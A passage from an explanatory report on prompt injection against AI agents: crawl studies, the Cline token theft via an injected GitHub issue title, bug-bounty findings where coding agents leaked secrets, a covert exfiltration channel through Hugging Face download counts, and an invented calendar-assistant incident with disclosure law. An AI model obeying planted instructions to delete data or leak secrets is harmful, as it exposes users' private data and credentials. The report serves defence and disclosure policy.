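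Plain text normally leaves out headers and code comments, so some of the prompts probably never reached the model in the plain-text version, and the rate for those that did would be higher. The longer versions exceeded some models' context windows, and a failure to answer for that reason doesn't show that the model resisted the prompt. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. The researchers didn't test agents with tools, so the experiment shows that some models obeyed the text but not that any agent took a harmful action.

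In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl for prompt injections. It searched for typical phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions meant to improve summaries, and traps for AI visitors, including a page that never finishes loading. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's machine. Most looked like individuals' experiments, and Google didn't find significant numbers of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

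Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no counts. The increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also didn't measure whether any agent had read the pages or obeyed them. AI News (2026) nevertheless reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". The study supports only the claim that people had planted text, which is the lowest rung of the ladder.

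Both studies probably miss the most careful attackers. The EchoLeak email was phrased as an ordinary business request, so a search for well-known injection phrases would have missed it. Common Crawl also contains no private mailboxes or calendars and very little social media. The studies are good evidence that crude planted text is rare on public pages and usually isn't meant to steal from anyone, but they can't show how many hostile emails reach agents.

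### Attacks with victims

Cases with confirmed victims are much harder to find. In the clearest one, Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant, disclosed in February 2026 that someone had used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of its command-line tool. People downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the eight or so hours it was available, and it installed OpenClaw on their computers without asking.

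Eight days earlier, security researcher Adnan Khan had published a way to steal Cline's publishing credentials. An attacker would put instructions in the title of a GitHub issue (a bug report or request), and an AI agent that sorted new issues would follow them. Khan says someone else found his test of the method and used it on Cline. The unauthorised release is well established. It probably started with prompt injection, since the method could reach the kind of token the attacker used, but the evidence for this is weaker.

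Other cited cases are weaker. The $47,000 cryptocurrency transfer in Brodt and colleagues' table was real money, but it came from Freysa, a public game in which players paid to try to talk an agent into releasing its prize fund. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes attackers who altered a purchasing agent's memory and got it to approve $5 million in fraudulent orders. It calls the case documented but doesn't name the company or cite a document. It gives no evidence for any of the steps leading to the claimed harm, so the case shouldn't be counted as a confirmed attack.

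### When a hosted service gets a CVE

A CVE identifier is a shared reference number for one vulnerability. Many software companies assign these numbers to flaws in their own products, under rules set by the CVE programme. The system developed around software that customers install, where they can use the number to identify what to update. With a hosted service such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the provider repairs its servers and customers may not need to do anything.

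The CVE programme's rules allow a CVE for a flaw in a service that only its provider runs, and such records carry a special tag. Providers largely decide for themselves whether to issue one. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would publish CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers didn't need to act, and Google Cloud adopted a similar policy that November. EchoLeak received its CVE under Microsoft's policy, while SafeBreach lists no CVE for the notification attack on Gemini.

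A CVE therefore shows that someone accepted the flaw as a vulnerability, but not that anyone exploited it. The lack of a CVE shows very little about a hosted assistant.

### Three paid reports without a CVE

In April 2026, several outlets reported that Anthropic, Google and GitHub had paid for reports of prompt injection in their coding agents but had issued no CVEs or public advisories. Researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University had submitted the reports. All three agents ran on GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically in response to events in a code project. Guan planted instructions in titles, issues or comments, and the agents revealed passwords and access tokens through GitHub itself.

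| Agent | Reward | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated it critical, blocked one tool and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

The responses come from Lyons and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The Next Web describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but the other two outlets give the amount.

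The claim seems to be right about those three reports in April 2026. Lyons asked all three vendors for comment and none replied. Anthropic had warned publicly, in its documentation, that its tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted proposals. But someone who had installed the tool months earlier would have had little reason to read the documentation again.

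The claim does not hold for coding agents in general. GitHub's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an advisory from 24 April, describes ways to bypass that agent's restrictions on trusted folders and tools. The flaw received a CVE two months later. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an attacker could use a malicious settings file to run code on the host machine before the agent's sandbox started. This weakness is different from Guan's, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) credits other people with reporting it, so this is not the CVE missing from his report. The MITRE record also includes CISA's assessment that there was no known exploitation.

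INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes a Claude Code flaw from June that let the agent open any address on the model-sharing site Hugging Face without asking the user. An attacker who got instructions into the agent's context window could make it request files from the attacker's pages there. Hugging Face counts each request as a download, so the attacker could read stolen data from the pattern of download counts. The attack depends on injection, but MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) classifies the flaw partly as an overly permissive list of allowed inputs. Vendors evidently find it easier to assign a CVE number to a defect in ordinary code, which has a first and last affected version, than to a model's tendency to follow an attacker's instructions.

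### Whether to publish

Guan argues that these flaws should be published because some users stay on old versions. Security scanners look for CVE numbers, so without one they won't flag the old version, and its users may never learn that they are exposed. This argument applies well to the Anthropic and Google tools, which projects can pin to a particular version, and less well to Copilot Agent, which runs on GitHub's infrastructure. Even for a hosted service, customers can use a published record to decide which months of their own logs to search. Public CVE numbers also make it possible to count these flaws, which OWASP had trouble doing when it ranked risks.

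The best argument against publishing is that a CVE usually implies that the newest version is safe. According to SecurityWeek, Guan believes the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different wording, because the company blocked one tool and left the agent with more access than it needed. A record that marked the flaw as fixed would give users false confidence. Numbering is also a problem, because attackers can reword an injection endlessly and nobody wants a CVE for every wording. And if a provider has already repaired a hosted service, another notice gives security teams more to read.

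These objections mostly concern how to write the record. A vendor could assign a number to the weakness in the software, such as a review agent that can run commands and read production passwords, and state that the update makes attacks harder without ruling them out. This approach seems clearly right for software that people install. For hosted services, a record is worth publishing if customers may have had data exposed or need to check their settings. The Next Web goes too far in claiming that no established framework exists for disclosing flaws in AI agents, because EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the flaws in the two coding agents were all handled under the existing one.

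### Legal duties to report

A CVE is usually voluntary, but some incidents bring legal deadlines. Four laws come up most often, and they cover very different events.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organisation responsible for the personal data | A security breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
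| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud services | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others | A warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days at most, 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
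| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

GDPR is the law most likely to apply to a leak caused by prompt injection. It doesn't require proof that the attacker read the data, so an organisation shouldn't wait for evidence that the attacker received it. If an assistant copies a colleague's medical appointment into an event that the whole office can open, that exposure is enough to count as a breach. The 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator starts when the organisation is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The organisation must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, and keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

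An injected action can also be a personal data breach, because GDPR's definition includes loss and alteration of data. Deleting an interview from a calendar qualifies if the event held a candidate's details, but the company may not have to notify anyone if it restores the event within the hour. When a vendor runs the assistant on a company's behalf, the vendor must tell the company about a breach without undue delay, and the company normally deals with the regulator. GDPR doesn't apply to a private person's use of their own calendar, although the assistant's provider may still have duties.

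A researcher's demonstration on invented data exposes nobody's personal information. For the same reason, Microsoft's notice about EchoLeak didn't by itself start the 72-hour reporting deadline for every customer. A customer who then found a matching email and a suspicious request in its logs would have had to investigate quickly. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only when the risk is high. The 72-hour rule applies unless such a change becomes law.

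NIS2 applies to fewer organisations and mainly to larger incidents. A leaked email title would rarely qualify, but an injected command that deleted a hospital's servers almost certainly would. A 2024 regulation sets more precise tests for cloud providers and some other digital services. These include a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, and the theft of trade secrets. A hostile email that the agent ignored is at most a near miss, which an organisation can report voluntarily.

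The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems, which include software that selects job applicants but not an ordinary calendar assistant. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In practice, the reporting duty starts to matter on the same dates. Even then, a candidate who gets a good score by hiding instructions in a CV probably hasn't caused a serious incident, unless the result also breaches a duty such as the ban on discrimination.

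Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. If an injection made an agent shut down part of a power grid, both the model's provider and the grid's operator could have to report it, under different laws.

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and hardly any prompt injection would meet its definition. A critical safety incident involves one of these:

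- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

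Stealing the contents of a mailbox meets none of these conditions, and neither does opening a window unless the consequences are extraordinary. California's separate data breach law is much more likely to apply to a leak.

### A model report

The company, people and events in this report are invented.

Fennwick Furniture, a Dutch company with 60 staff, reports an incident with its calendar assistant. At 09:02 on 5 May 2026, a recruiter asked the assistant for the day's events. The assistant deleted a 14:00 job interview and created a new event with details of three private interviews, including one candidate's request for wheelchair access. Everyone in the company could open the new event.

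| Claim | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text found | Yes | An invitation from an outside address, received on 4 May and saved with its headers |
| Text retrieved | Yes | The log of the text given to the model at 09:02 includes the invitation's description |
| Model obeyed | Very likely | On a copy of the calendar, the assistant repeated both actions in 13 of 20 runs with the invitation and in none of 20 without it |
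| Action attempted | Yes | The log has both tool calls with their full details |
| Action completed | Yes | The calendar's history shows the deletion and the new event |
| Data received | Not established | The calendar doesn't record who opens an event, and the sender of the invitation had no access to it |
| Harm confirmed | Yes, limited | The candidate arrived to find no interviewer, and the interview took place on 7 May |

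IT staff confirmed the exposure at 15:00 on 6 May. They saved a copy of the new event, removed it from the calendar, restored the interview and withdrew the assistant's permission to create or delete events. Because the exposed details included health information, Fennwick notified the Dutch data protection authority at 11:00 on 8 May, 44 hours after becoming aware of the breach. It also told the three candidates.

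Fennwick isn't in a sector that NIS2 covers. The assistant doesn't select candidates and isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act. The event is far below the threshold in SB 53.

Fennwick sent the invitation and the logs to the assistant's vendor on 6 May. The vendor hasn't yet confirmed a vulnerability, assigned a severity score or decided whether to request a CVE. Fennwick doesn't know whether any of its staff read the exposed details, or whether other customers received the same invitation.
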